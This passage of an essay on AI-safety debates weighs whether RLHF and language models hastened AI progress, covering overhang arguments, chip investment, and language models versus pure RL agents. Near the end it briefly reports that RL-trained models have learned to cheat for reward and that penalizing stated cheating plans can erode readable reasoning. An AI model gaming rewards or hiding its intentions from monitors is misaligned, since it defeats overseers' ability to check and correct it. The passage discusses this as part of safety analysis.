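Christiano also argued that if companies avoided RLHF, they would create what he called an overhang. People would underestimate AI for longer, so progress would be slower at first but more abrupt once they noticed what it could do. For the same reason, he preferred a world where training the first transformative system costs \$10 billion to one where it costs \$1 billion, since lower initial spending leaves more room for a sudden increase.

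Ngo replied that work takes time, so people usually get further if they start earlier. He added that safety researchers had found reasons to speed up nearly every input to AI, until no bottleneck remained to slow progress later. One commenter thought he had misread the argument, which is about how fast AI improves once it becomes dangerous, not when it becomes dangerous. On that argument, if dangerous systems arrive sooner, there will be fewer chips to run them on, so they should improve more slowly.

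That reply holds only if early progress doesn't also increase the supply of chips, and the commenter conceded that impressive systems attract investment in hardware. According to a figure Ngo cites, AI investment made up 39 percent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. To the extent that chatbots caused this spending, they helped create the abundance of hardware that early progress was supposed to avoid. Marks, who defended much of Christiano's reasoning, also thought the overhang arguments looked bad or half-baked in retrospect.

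### Language models as the safer route

Ngo recalls people arguing that language models were a safer path to AGI than DeepMind's RL agents. An agent trained from scratch by RL gets all its skill from pursuing reward, so a flaw in the reward can affect everything it learns. A language model learns most of what it can do by imitating text, and early RLHF changed it only slightly. It also works in words that people can read. Marks counts this readability among the advantages of today's systems, along with their usefulness on tasks that no program can check, and thinks both come largely from building AI out of language models.

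Ngo considers the argument insincere, because people who feared RL should have hesitated to pioneer its use on language models. But someone who feared RL could believe, without contradiction, that a little RL after a lot of imitation is safer than RL alone. Christiano thought RLHF was probably no more dangerous than imitation for a given level of usefulness, though he was uncertain and wanted experiments.

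The argument has lost force for a different reason. Developers now train language models with far more RL, much of it on long tasks, and some of these models have learned to score well by cheating. Training still begins with imitation, but imitation no longer explains almost all of the models' behavior.

Readable reasoning has lasted better, and investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on it. But training can destroy this advantage, as OpenAI had shown when it penalized stated plans to cheat.

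Nobody has built an equally capable agent by RL alone, so there is nothing to compare today's language models with. Language models may have been the safer route, but Ngo thinks they turned out to be a crucial bottleneck for AI in general. If so, the researchers who sped up their development also left less time to prepare for whatever came next.
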